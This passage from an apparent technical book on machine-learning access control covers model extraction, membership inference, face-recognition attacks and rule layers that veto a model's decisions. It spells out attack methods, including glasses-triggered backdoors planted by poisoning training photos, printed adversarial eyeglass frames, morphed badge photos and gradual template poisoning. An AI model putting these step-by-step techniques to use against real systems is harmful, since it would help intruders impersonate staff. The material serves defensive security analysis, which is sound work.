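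A copy's average fidelity is also a poor guide to whether an evasion will transfer to the original model, because the combination of values an attacker wants may be rare in ordinary data. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna and colleagues (2025) measured fidelity on ordinary test records and on inputs drawn uniformly from the full range of possible values. Fidelity on the uniform inputs is more informative here, although an attacker would still have to check that the record he wants could exist.

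### Measurements on other tabular models

The recent measurements come from classifiers that make other kinds of decisions, so they apply to access control only by analogy. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested extraction on six datasets and five kinds of tabular classifier to see whether explanations reveal anything an attacker couldn't find out without them.

One study started from Autolycus, an earlier attack that uses explanations to choose its next queries. Rankings of the most important attributes gave the attack no systematic advantage over choosing attributes at random. The explanation tool LIME also divides each numerical attribute into ranges, and knowing the boundaries of those ranges improved fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. By default, LIME places the boundaries at the quartiles of its background data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate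 nearly the same values without asking for an explanation.

CUTPURSE, the attack that Magara and colleagues built on this finding, also searches between records that received opposite answers. On numerical attributes, its fidelity was 16.3 points higher than Autolycus's when the service withheld the ranges, and 7 points higher than Autolycus's when Autolycus had them. So a company that hides this part of an explanation may gain little protection. The attacker in these tests received full probabilities, knew what kind of model to build and had data from the same source, which made the task easier than it would be for most employees. CUTPURSE's advantage may also be smaller in access control, where most attributes are categorical.

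Counterfactual explanations can reveal more. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack that reached about 93% fidelity on census records with 1,000 queries. Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees exactly, but their method needs a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within limits the attacker chooses. Magara and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic for most deployed systems.

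Membership inference has had more uneven results. Oksuz and colleagues review an older study of loan applications, in which the attack measured the distance from each record to its counterfactual. It identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several tests on a census dataset and a diabetes dataset, it did little better than guessing.

Even the stronger result would give the fraud suspect mostly false leads. If 40 of 5,000 employees requested the investigation files, an attack with the same error rates would correctly flag about two of them and wrongly flag about 50 other employees. Each flagged employee would have about a 4% chance of having requested the files, compared with 0.8% for any employee before the attack. The risk to particular people can be higher than average, however, because unusual records tend to leak more. The only doctor with an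 emergency exception may be much easier to identify than a typical employee.

### Limiting what the answers reveal

Limits on queries work best against attacks that need many answers. If a hospital allowed each account 100 requests a day, learning the health system's policy with 40,862 requests from one account would take more than a year. The auditor would face the same delay without an exemption or a separate copy of the decision point. A busy emergency doctor might also reach the limit, so the hospital should then ask her for a second factor instead of blocking her. But Mira needed only three probabilities, and Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack that copied a logistic regression closely with 100 queries. Hospital staff can also get around a per-account limit by pooling their answers.

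Query monitoring looks for unusual patterns rather than a high total number of queries. Magara and colleagues mention PRADA, a detector designed for attacks on deep neural networks. Such a monitor has an advantage in access control, because every request comes with an authenticated name and most honest requests succeed. If 7% of a user's requests normally fail, as in the Kaggle data, the chance of 20 or more refusals in 100 independent requests is less than one in 50,000. Real refusals aren't independent, though, and an employee whose profile lists the wrong department may be refused all day. The monitor will miss an attacker who learns from requests that he and his colleagues make in their normal work.

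Ordinary users lose almost nothing if the score is withheld, since the enforcement point needs only true or false. Auditors can read the scores in a restricted log. Rounding the score is a weaker measure. With one decimal place, Mira's increase in logins from 0.2 to 0.6 has no visible effect, but an increase to 1 changes the displayed probability from 0.2 to 0.4. She could then estimate the weight at about 1.2, which is close enough to show her that logging in more will help. Removing the score completely doesn't stop every attack either. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites OSLO, an attack that infers membership with high precision from a classifier's labels alone. Attackers can also search for an evasion using only permit and deny answers.

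Withholding explanations causes more trouble for legitimate users. A doctor whom the model wrongly refuses needs to know which field to correct, and without an explanation she has to wait for an administrator. The company could send the full explanation to the administrator and tell the doctor only about attributes that someone else verifies. An attacker could still work out his own explanations from the model's answers, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, but he would need more queries.

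Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, usually by adding random noise during training. Including a particular record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, a guarantee of the same form as certified removal in machine unlearning. With ε = 1, a membership attack that wrongly flags 1% of records can correctly identify at most 2.7%, so the 5.13% result on loan applications would be impossible. But an employee usually has several authorization tuples, and if she has six, the limit for all of them together is a factor of e^6, or about 400, which offers no useful protection. The company would have to apply the guarantee to each person's whole set of records, which generally requires more noise.

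The same limit can also cause a model to deny legitimate requests. Suppose only one record shows that a doctor may open another ward's files in an emergency, and a model trained without it would grant her request 2% of the time. With ε = 1, training on the record can raise this to at most 5.4%. The model therefore can't reliably learn her exception, and the company would have to handle it some other way. Differential privacy also does little to protect the policy from extraction, since a rule supported by hundreds of records doesn't depend on any one of them.

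## Models that recognise faces and behaviour

An authorization model determines what an account may access but doesn't check who is using it, so a correct decision about Alice's account can still let in a thief. Authentication has to connect the account to the person. Trained models now do part of this by comparing a face, a fingerprint or a set of habits with a stored example.

### From a photograph to a match

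A face recognition system starts by enrolling Alice. A neural network converts her photograph into a template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that should come out similar for every photograph of her and different for other people. When somebody later claims to be Alice, the network converts a new photograph in the same way and the system compares the two lists. A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

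similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Lists from unrelated people typically score near 0. With a threshold of 0.4, the system accepts any face whose list is within about 66 degrees of Alice's template. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, where the system accepts the wrong person, but increases false non-matches, where it rejects the right one.

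The false match rate depends on who the impostor is. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier test for the US Department of Homeland Security, 63% of systems rejected random impostors more than 99.99% of the time. Impostors of the same demographic group as their victim were ten times more successful. Close relatives are even harder to tell apart. Slides from NIST show two commercial algorithms falsely matching twins and siblings, with scores that random strangers would reach in fewer than one in two million comparisons.

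The chance of a false match also grows with the number of comparisons. If a door camera compares each face with all 5,000 employees at a false match rate of one in 10,000, a stranger has about a 39% chance of matching somebody, assuming the comparisons are independent. A door that reads a badge first makes only one comparison.

A false permit may open a single file, but a false match lets the attacker open everything that Alice can. The authorization model then correctly permits each request, and the system logs it under Alice's name. The input is also easier to manipulate in some ways, because an attacker controls his own face and whatever he holds in front of the camera, whereas Mira couldn't change her clearance in the database. He has less control over the lighting, the angle and the camera's noise.

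### Habits as evidence

Behavioural models compare habits instead of faces. Some measure typing rhythm or mouse movements. A login-risk model uses the device, place and time of each sign-in.

Suppose one login in 10,000 comes from a thief. An unfamiliar device appears in 3% of genuine logins and 90% of thieves' logins, so it multiplies the odds of theft by 30. An unfamiliar country appears in 1% of genuine logins and 50% of thieves' logins, so it multiplies the odds by 50. If the two signs are independent, a login with both has about a 13% probability of being a theft. That is 1,300 times the usual risk, but about seven in eight of these logins still come from employees, who may have replaced a lost laptop on a business trip. Asking for more proof of identity therefore makes more sense than blocking them.

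A thief can remove one of the signs, perhaps for a few dollars, by connecting through a computer in Alice's own country. The probability then falls to about 0.15%, and a system that asks questions only above 1% will let him in. He has changed his recorded attributes, much as Mira did.

### False enrolment and morphed photographs

If an impostor enrols his own face under Alice's name, the system will recognise him as Alice from then on, and a more accurate matcher will do so more reliably. Remote enrolment usually depends on an identity document, and software is poor at checking those. In 2025, the Maryland Test Facility tested seven document checkers for the Department of Homeland Security in the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one met the target for security and a different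 one met the goal for usability.

Matching a selfie to the photograph on a document works better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that five of 16 vendors met every goal in a test with 1,632 volunteers. But a match doesn't show that the document is genuine, because a forger can put a photograph of the person taking the selfie on it.

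A morph is a single photograph that blends two faces. If an employee submits a morph of himself and an accomplice as his badge photo, both may be able to use the badge. In the simplified picture of templates as directions, two unrelated people are 90 degrees apart and an ideal morph lies halfway, 45 degrees from each. Its similarity to both is 0.71, well above the threshold of 0.4. A network that separates people better doesn't help much, because the midpoint of a right angle is still 45 degrees from either side.

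This may partly explain a result that Mei Ngan of NIST presented in May 2026. Leading face recognition algorithms have made far fewer errors on ordinary photographs over the past seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs has fallen little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. The result comes from NIST's *FATE MORPH* test, which measures how often a morph matches both people whose faces it combines, with the threshold set for a false match rate of one in 10,000.

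Separate detectors look for morphs in two ways. A single-image detector examines the submitted photograph for traces of blending, such as odd textures around the iris or nostrils. A differential detector compares the submitted photograph with a second one known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when the threshold was set to flag one genuine photograph in 100. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed 5% of the morphs made with the university's own technique.

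Single-image detectors still depend on familiar software. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Unveils Guidelines to Help Spot Face Morphing Attempts* reports that they detect up to 100% of morphs made with tools they have trained on, but under 40% of those made with other tools. Differential detectors are more consistent. Ngan's 2026 example, one of the best detectors, catches roughly 72% of morphs while flagging one genuine photograph in 100.

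Whether a 72% detection rate is useful depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows. If ten of 10,000 submitted photographs are morphs, this detector would flag about seven of them and 100 genuine ones. The EU project iMARS allowed more false alarms. Its target for differential detectors was to miss under 10% of morphs while flagging at most 6% of genuine photographs, and Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform image quality research results encouraging* reports that they met it in all benchmarks. At those limits, a detector checking the same 10,000 photographs would catch about nine morphs and flag about 600 genuine photographs.

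Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, describe another drawback of morph detectors. Adding one to a border gate can increase the number of honest travellers turned away, so the operator may make the face matcher less strict to compensate, which lets through more ordinary impostors. They also say that trusted photo capture significantly reduces the threat from morphs. An employer can usually arrange this more easily than a passport agency, by taking the badge photograph itself.

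### Templates that update themselves

Faces change with age, so some systems blend each accepted photograph into the stored template. An attacker can use this to move Alice's template towards his own face.

Suppose every accepted photograph contributes 10% of the new template. The attacker's face is 90 degrees from Alice's, too far to match, so he presents a blended face 60 degrees from her template. The system accepts it, and the template moves about five degrees towards him. After five such logins, each with a blend slightly closer to his own face, the template has moved 26 degrees. His real face is now only 64 degrees away and scores 0.44, which is enough for the system to accept it. Alice's own logins pull the template back, so the attack would work best while she is on leave.

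Limiting the template's total movement works better than also comparing each new photograph with the original template. If the template can move no more than 20 degrees, the attacker's face stays at least 70 degrees away and never matches. Alice may have to enrol again in person after some years, but that gives somebody a chance to check who she is. The comparison would not stop the attacker, because blends 65 degrees from the original would still pass and could eventually pull the template almost that far.

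### Backdoors that somebody can wear

An attacker can also corrupt the network before anyone enrols. In the best-known early experiment, Chen, Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses (*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, 2017). They assumed an attacker who knew neither the network nor the rest of the training data, such as a dishonest member of the team collecting photographs.

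The attacker pasted a glasses pattern onto photographs of various people and labelled them all as the target, who could be an executive with access to most rooms. With 57 planted images in a training set of about 600,000, the network identified about 90% of faces wearing the pattern as the target. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without the planted images, and other glasses never triggered the backdoor. A filter that removed the 5% most unusual training images caught none of the planted images it was tested on.

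The attack was less reliable with real glasses. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles and tested each person on a network that had never received that person's photographs. With sunglasses and 40 planted images, the attack worked in every photograph of two friends, but for the other three it sometimes failed even with 200 planted images. With reading glasses and 80 planted images, it worked from at least one angle for every wearer, which may be enough at a door that allows several tries.

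*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) studied other worn objects. It assumed that the attacker could photograph people from the dataset while they wore the trigger and could plant images under every identity, which is more access than most insiders would have.

These results don't transfer directly to every current system. Chen and colleagues attacked a classifier whose training labels included the target's identity. If a company buys a trained network and only stores templates for its staff, planting photographs labelled "Alice" at the company amounts to false enrolment. To plant a backdoor, the attacker would have to tamper with the supplier's training data, where Alice probably doesn't appear.

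### Three ways to deceive a finished system

An attacker who can't alter the training data can still deceive the system when it checks a face. In a presentation attack, he shows the sensor a fake, such as a mask, a printed photograph or an image on a screen. The idea is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli mention work from before 2004 in which Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint readers with plastic-like fingers.

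In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with a recorded or synthetic video, for example through software on their own phone. The fake never passes in front of the camera, so there is no paper edge or screen glare to detect.

An optimized disturbance is a pattern calculated to make the matching network fail. The attacker can inject it as altered pixels or wear it on his face. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed such patterns on glasses frames. The wearer was a live person, so a check for masks or screens would have found no fake face.

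They first changed whole faces digitally, by an average of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel, and succeeded every time. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would drown such a change. They therefore confined the pattern to the frames and searched for colours *r* that minimized

Σ *L*(*x* + *r*, target) + κ₁·TV(*r*) + κ₂·NPS(*r*)

The sum covers many photographs *x* of the wearer, so that one pattern works across small changes of pose. The TV term penalises sharp differences between neighbouring points, because cameras blur such detail, and the NPS term penalises colours the printer can't reproduce. Printing a pair of frames cost about 22 cents. Three of the researchers wore them in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, and tried to be recognised as randomly chosen people.

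| Target | People the network knew | Success | Success with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milla Jovovich | 10 | 88% | 48% |
| Another researcher | 10 | 88% | 75% |
| Clive Owen | 10 | 16% | 0% |
| John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Colin Powell | 143 | 16% | 0% |

*Impersonation attempts by Sharif and colleagues.*

The right-hand column is more relevant to access control because, without a threshold, the network has to name somebody from its list, however poor the resemblance. Even with a threshold, two of the six attempts succeeded every time. All six used white-box knowledge of the network, and with so few wearers the percentages are weak evidence about other people. *FACESEC* later tested five face recognition systems and found that knowing a network's architecture helped a black-box attacker significantly more than knowing its training data.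 A company that uses a published design therefore gives attackers the more useful of the two.

### What liveness tests measure

A liveness check tests whether the face belongs to a live person in front of the camera. A passive check analyses the image, while an active one requires the user to do something, such as turn her head. Testers measure the share of fakes a check accepts and the share of genuine users it refuses.

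RIVR tested six active and twelve passive liveness detection systems, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* (2026). Only three active systems and one passive system kept missed attacks within the required limit. The successful passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, refused under 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3%, refused 4.8% and took 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but refused about 6% of genuine users.

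A good liveness check is well worth having against printed photographs and masks, but a buyer can't assume that a product is good. If each fake has a 1.7% chance of passing, an attacker who gets three independent attempts has a 5% chance of passing at least once, and one who gets twenty has a 29% chance, although the fake must also match Alice's template. Locking the account after a few failures helps, but it also locks out some honest users. At a 4.8% refusal rate, a company with 5,000 employees would turn away 240 of them at the first try each morning.

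Combining detectors can reduce errors. NIST evaluated 82 passive algorithms in 2023, and Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* highlights the improvement from using several together. The gain should be largest when the detectors miss different kinds of fake.

These error rates do not apply to injected synthetic video, because RIVR's liveness track and NIST's 2023 evaluation measured presentation attacks. A detector that looks for signs of a mask or screen may accept a clean video file. Asking the user to turn their head can defeat a recording, but an attacker using real-time face-swapping software could comply. A more direct defence is to verify where the video came from, for instance by having the camera sign its output and checking the app for tampering. This is feasible for a door camera whose hardware and wiring the company owns,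 but much harder for sign-ins from home, where the attacker can use a phone he controls completely. Until a vendor can show results for injection attacks, its RIVR score supports using the product at the door but not for remote access to payroll.

### Adding a second factor

Adding a hardware key to a face check means an attacker must get past both. If one fake in 50 passes the face check and one attacker in 1,000 can get Alice's key, only one in 50,000 will manage both, provided the two are independent, which they often aren't. A thief who steals an unlocked phone may also get the key stored on it. If Alice can replace a lost key by sending a selfie, an attacker can report the key lost and then only needs to fool the face check.

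The system should ask for the key before every sensitive operation, not only when the login-risk score is high, because a thief who connects from Alice's own country would get a low score and never have to produce the key.

A key gives little protection against two people who cooperate. If an employee submitted a morphed badge photograph so that an accomplice could get in, the employee can lend the accomplice the key too. Only a photograph taken by the company, or a guard who knows the employee, is likely to stop them.

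## Fixed rules around a learned decision

A company can also plan for its model to be wrong. The model classifies each request as permit or deny, and then a small program checks the request against a fixed list of things that nobody may do. If the request matches an entry on the list, the program refuses it regardless of the model's decision. Otherwise, the program follows the model's decision.

The entries are called clauses, and the requests they cover form the hard-deny set. For the design files, one clause might refuse anyone without a clearance. Mira then couldn't get in even if she logged in every day and declared every skill the project needs. The program has no trained parts, so it can be short enough for somebody to check line by line. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati call it a shield and trace the idea to the reference monitor, a checkpoint for every access, which dates from a 1972 study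 for the US Air Force.

### What the fixed layer guarantees

Write *H* for the hard-deny set. For a request *x*, the fixed layer returns

- deny, if *x* is in *H*
- the model's proposal, if it isn't.

The layer denies every request in *H*, whatever the model outputs, so there can be no false permits there, even if an attacker has poisoned the model or replaced it with one that permits everything. The layer doesn't change decisions outside *H*, so the model's false permits there still take effect. Both results assume that the layer receives the correct attributes, runs on every request and makes the final decision.

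If some attributes are wrong, the layer will miss some of the requests it should refuse. Let ε be the share of requests in *H* that it misses, and *g* the share of those missed requests that the model grants. The share of *H* that gets through is then ε*g*, which can't exceed ε. For example, if the layer misses 2% of the requests in *H* and the model refuses 70% of those, 0.6% of *H* gets through.

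In the test where missing attributes made Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's fixed rules miss 59.8% of the hard-deny requests, an ordinary trained model granted only 2.8% of all hard-deny requests, because it refused most of the ones the rules missed. A model that permitted everything granted the full 59.8%. Wrong attributes can also make the rules refuse requests outside *H*. This causes false denials but can't cause false permits, so the two errors need separate figures.

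The bound is an average over requests, but an attacker chooses his request deliberately. If Omar can reliably keep his suspension out of the message to the decision point, his request will be among the missed 2% every time.

The hard-deny list is still needed even with a strict threshold. The strict gate on E-Document held false permits to 1% of all forbidden requests, but it still granted about 0.2% of those in the hard-deny set. On the policy the researchers wrote, a gate set at 5% granted 4.6% of the set. A gate limits the average error across forbidden requests but doesn't guarantee that any particular one, such as a request for the payroll file, will be denied.

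### Lists that forbid too much

The layer is only as reliable as the clauses in its list. Suppose the intended policy makes an exception for 30 team members who lack a clearance. The clearance clause would deny access to all 30, and retraining the model would not restore it. A clause is sound if it denies no request that the policy grants.

In a preprint of October 2026, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured how often clauses written from a policy's prose are sound, using all five public policies in ABAC Lab. Three are small examples that Xu and Stoller wrote, for a hospital, a university and a project office, with 1,008 to 6,732 possible requests each. The other two are E-Document and Workforce, which is for a service that plans technicians' work and has 794,250 possible requests.

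One author read the prose descriptions, but not the formal rules, and wrote a clause for every sentence that looked like a prohibition. A program then checked each clause against every possible request and counted the requests that the policy grants but the clause would refuse.

Some clauses failed because they added a restriction that the policy sentence doesn't contain. For example, one sentence in the hospital policy lets the author of an item read it, but a clause that forbids everyone else to read the item goes beyond that sentence. The researchers therefore counted separately the clauses that transcribe an explicit restriction, from sentences with "only", "except" or "unless".

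Unlike the author, the three language models in the study had not seen the audit's verdicts, and together they too got more than half of these clauses wrong. The table gives each writer's results. Its counts of unsound clauses include only those from explicit restrictions.

| Clause writer | Unsound clauses | Clauses that cover nothing | E-Document grants refused | Workforce grants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
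| Author | 16 of 23 | 0 | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 4 | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 5 | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 3 | 70.2% | 78.0% |

The last two columns show that if a company used a writer's whole list without checking it, the layer would refuse between 16% and 78% of everything the policy grants. These figures weight every possible request equally, although people make some requests daily and others once a year. The company would know within the hour if a bad clause stopped the sales team from sending invoices, but a clause that stopped an auditor who opens invoices once a quarter could go unnoticed for months, and the refusal would look like the result of an overly strict model.

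The evidence is narrow because the main result comes from two policies, E-Document and Workforce, the only ones with explicit restrictions. Their users and resources are artificial, and Bui and colleagues left out conditions that depend on time. The researchers had no operational logs, tested no practising policy writers, and used three language models, all from one company. The errors they report are certain, since the program found each wrongly refused request, but another organization's error rate could be quite different.

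### How an accurate clause goes wrong

Rule 7 of E-Document lets only the sales department send, view or search invoices. The author's clause refused these operations to everyone outside sales. It covered 61,932 requests. The policy grants 6,489 of them, which is nearly a fifth of all the access granted in E-Document.

The policy has 25 rules, and a request succeeds if any one of them permits it. The set of granted requests is therefore a union:

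*G* = *R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*₂₅

Rule 7 is in a passage about one bank's invoices, and its "only" limits who gets access through that rule. Rule 12 is in a passage about audits at the same bank, and it lets auditors read invoices. The hard-deny clause applies Rule 7's "only" to the whole union, so it cancels the auditors' permission too.

Limiting each clause to the company named in its section repaired only 11 of 79 unsound clauses across the study. Two of the language models did this for Rule 7, but their clauses still failed because Rule 12 belongs to the same bank. It does work when the conflicting rules belong to different companies. In Workforce, one company lets only its provisioning group receive notices about refilling stock, while another lets only technical support receive them. The author applied the provisioning restriction to everybody and so refused 20 legitimate requests. All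 three models applied each restriction only to its own company and made no error on either sentence.

A second reader is unlikely to catch most of these mistakes. Fifteen sentences led every writer who used them to write an unsound clause. Even the author's sound explicit restrictions were fragile. When the researchers removed one condition at a time, 14 of the 21 resulting versions refused legitimate requests.

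Comparing a clause with its source sentence doesn't help either. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) criticizes existing methods for checking mainly the form of extracted rules, and tests whether each rule matches the meaning of its sentence. This test catches well-formed rules that misread the text, but the author's clause would pass because it matches Rule 7.

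### Clauses that cover nothing

A clause can also pass the soundness check because it covers no requests and therefore cannot refuse a legitimate one. Researchers call such clauses vacuous, and 12 of the models' 113 clauses were of this kind. For example, Rule 25 of E-Document restricts what registered private receivers may do, but all 16 private receivers in the data are unregistered. Each of the three language models wrote a clause from this rule, and all three clauses were vacuous.

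Vocabulary is another cause. The Workforce description uses the word "create" for work orders, but the system has separate actions for one-time and recurrent orders and none called "create". A clause that forbids "create" will never match anything, and an administrator who reads it will think the company has a protection it lacks.

The remedy is to count the requests that each clause covers and question any clause that covers none. These counts can change: when the first private receiver registers, the Rule 25 clauses will begin to refuse requests, and nobody will have tested them on one. A company should therefore repeat both checks whenever its users, resources or policy change.

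### Checking every request

Testing a random sample of requests is a poor substitute for testing all of them. If a clause wrongly refuses 400 of 600,000 requests, each random request has a one in 1,500 chance of exposing the error. A sample of 1,000 misses it with probability

(1 − 1/1,500)^1,000 ≈ 0.51.

The provisioning clause, with 20 errors among 794,250 requests, would pass such a test about 97.5% of the time. Sampling only from the 6,400 requests that the clause covers would miss the errors only about 4% of the time. But there is little reason to sample a policy of this size. On a 2014 laptop, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati built the full E-Document table in under half a second and checked 55 clauses from all five policies in about a tenth of a second.

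A program cannot list every request when a policy depends on attributes such as price, which can take a huge number of values. It can instead use a solver, which uses logic to search for a request that matches the clause and that the policy grants. If no such request can exist, the clause is sound.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, already sells a product that uses this kind of analysis. The product's gateway sits between an AI agent and its tools and checks each action against rules written in a policy language called Cedar. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example with two conflicting rules. A permit rule lets gold customers process refunds below $100, while a forbid rule blocks gold and platinum customers from processing refunds below $500. In Cedar, a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, so the permit rule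 here has no effect. The analysis finds this conflict before the rules go into use. It also finds rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum.

A person still has to decide which rule, if any, is wrong, because a forbid rule that cancels a permission may be a mistake or a suspension that HR intended.

The soundness check also compares the clauses with a complete formal policy, and a company that has one may not need a model to make its decisions. A company without one could use its existing permissions, but these contain errors too. A clause that keeps HR staff out of the sales invoices would conflict with the access that Alice kept when she left sales, so the program would report a correct clause as unsound. A person would then have to examine the list of conflicts, which is still much better than finding them one refusal at a time.

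### Agreeing on the policy first

Another approach is to settle what the policy should do before writing it. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a language model breaks a requirements document into small conditions, which a reviewer approves one by one. A program then uses these conditions to calculate floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is the most that it may allow. In the paper's example, a musician shares her new album through a web app. One floor requires the policy to let band members download any track that isn't under embargo, and the ceiling limits downloads to the band and the producer.

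A language model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against every floor and ceiling. If the policy fails a check, the model is told which one and whether to loosen or tighten the rules. When the document doesn't make clear whether a list of allowed cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. For Rule 7, the reviewer has to say whether sales staff are the only people who may read invoices or just the only ones mentioned in that passage.

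Vatsa and colleagues compared the results with 200 reference policies. AutoCedar produced an exactly equivalent policy in 178 cases, and the same language model working directly from the text did so in 132. Three of AutoCedar's runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies passed all their own checks but were incorrect because the approved floors or ceilings were wrong. In 16 of these cases, a floor required access that the reference policy denies. The test was fairly easy for both methods, since a language model had written the requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most real documents. The study didn't test AutoCedar with human reviewers approving the conditions.

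Verifying the software that applies the rules addresses a different risk. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) replaces the usual rule interpreter with generated code that a machine has checked against the rules. According to the paper, such methods move trust elsewhere rather than remove it. If Rule 7's clause is on the list, even a perfectly verified program will lock out the auditors.

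### How much a checked list protects

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also put their lists around classifiers trained with 15% of the labels wrong. They compared the author's full list with a shorter one containing only the clauses found to be sound.

| System | False permits, E-Document | False denials, E-Document | False permits, Workforce | False denials, Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 30.3% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
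| With the checked list | 28.4% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 3.1% |
| With the unchecked list | 8.0% | 53.8% | 15.8% | 58.0% |

The E-Document classifier alone granted 41% of the requests in the hard-deny set. As the theory predicts, adding the checked list blocked all of them, and no legitimate user lost access. But the set covered only 4.2% of possible requests, so the overall improvement was small. About 161,000 false permits would remain across all of E-Document.

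A company that looked only at false permits would choose the unchecked list, especially on E-Document, and would then refuse more than half of all legitimate requests.

A short list of clauses can still be worth having if it covers the requests that would do the most damage. Twenty clauses that protect payroll, patient records and administrator access may prevent more harm than a longer list chosen to cover as many requests as possible. Each added clause also increases the risk of wrongly denying someone access.

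### Dividing requests between rules and a model

In a hybrid system, where a model decides only the requests that the written rules don't cover, how requests are divided between the two needs as much care as the hard-deny list. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed machine learning systems with millions of users and found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the models' outputs, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

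A hybrid needs rules that permit some requests, deny others and leave the rest undecided. Ordinary policy miners don't produce such rules, because their policies deny any request that no rule permits. Some miners also produce deny rules, but their policies still apply a default to every request the rules don't cover.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tried to get around this. They first took a set of mined permit rules and treated unmatched requests as undecided, but the rules then covered less than 5% of requests and could never deny anything. Next they mined permit and deny rules together and kept the highest-ranked ones up to a limit. With either of the two most common rankings, every set they kept contained only deny rules, on all four policies tested and at all three limits. This happened because forbidden requests are so numerous that deny rules match far more records. Choosing permit and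 deny rules alternately solved the problem.

Whether a hybrid is better than the model alone depends on the requests that the rules cover, since the model decides the others in both systems. If the rules cover a share *c* of requests, the change in the error rate is

*c* × (rules' error rate − model's error rate),

with both error rates measured on the covered requests. The share *c* has to be measured separately for allowed and forbidden requests. On E-Document, the alternating rules covered 74% of the allowed requests but only 12% of the forbidden ones.

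The table shows why a comparison must report both kinds of error. Lift, in the middle row, measures how much more common a rule's outcome is among the records it matches than in all the data, so it favours permits, which are rare.

| Rules kept for E-Document | False permits: rules | False permits: model | False denials: rules | False denials: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most matching records (all deny) | 0% | 30.3% | 100% | 5.8% |
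| Highest lift (all permit) | 100% | 71.5% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Permit and deny alternately | 12.5% | 24.0% | 1.1% | 4.4% |

*Error rates on the requests that each set of rules covers.*

Rules that always deny can't make a false permit, so they would look best in a study that reported only false permits. Rules that always permit would likewise look best if the study reported only false denials. Only the alternating rules beat the model on both measures.

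Even that result held for only one of four versions of the classifier. It held when between 2% and 15% of the training labels were wrong, but not with clean labels or with 25% wrong. With a tuned threshold, the classifier made fewer false permits than the rules but still more false denials.

On Workforce, no set of rules was better on both measures. The alternating rules reduced the whole system's false permits from 19.8% to 18.7% and raised false denials from 3.1% to 4.6%. Which system is better depends on the requests people make. If 93% of requests were legitimate, as in the Kaggle data, and the error rates stayed the same, the hybrid would prevent about 0.08 false permits per 100 requests and add 1.4 false denials. It would be worth using only if a false permit did at least 18 times as much harm as a false denial. If people made every possible request equally often, only 2% would be legitimate.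 The hybrid would then be better unless a false denial did about 36 times as much harm as a false permit.

### Letting the model only restrict access

A company with a written policy can choose to grant requests only when both the policy and the model permit them. This blocks every request the policy forbids, whereas a hard-deny list blocks only those somebody thought to include. Poisoning the model or planting a backdoor in it therefore can't give anyone access beyond what the policy allows.

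Requiring both the policy and the model to permit a request leads to more false denials. Suppose the policy has a false permit rate of 2% and a false denial rate of 1%, while both rates are 5% for the model. The combined system has a false permit rate of at most 2%, and possibly far lower, but a false denial rate between 5% and 6%. An extortionist who wants to shut doctors out of patient records could still attack the model. The arrangement also removes much of the reason for using a model, since somebody has to keep the written policy up to date.

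AWS's gateway limits an AI agent in a similar way. It blocks every action by default, so the agent can choose only among those that the written rules allow. Here the model makes requests instead of judging them, but the rules limit its mistakes in the same way. The gateway can also hide tools that the rules never allow, so the agent doesn't try to use them.

### Letting a person decide

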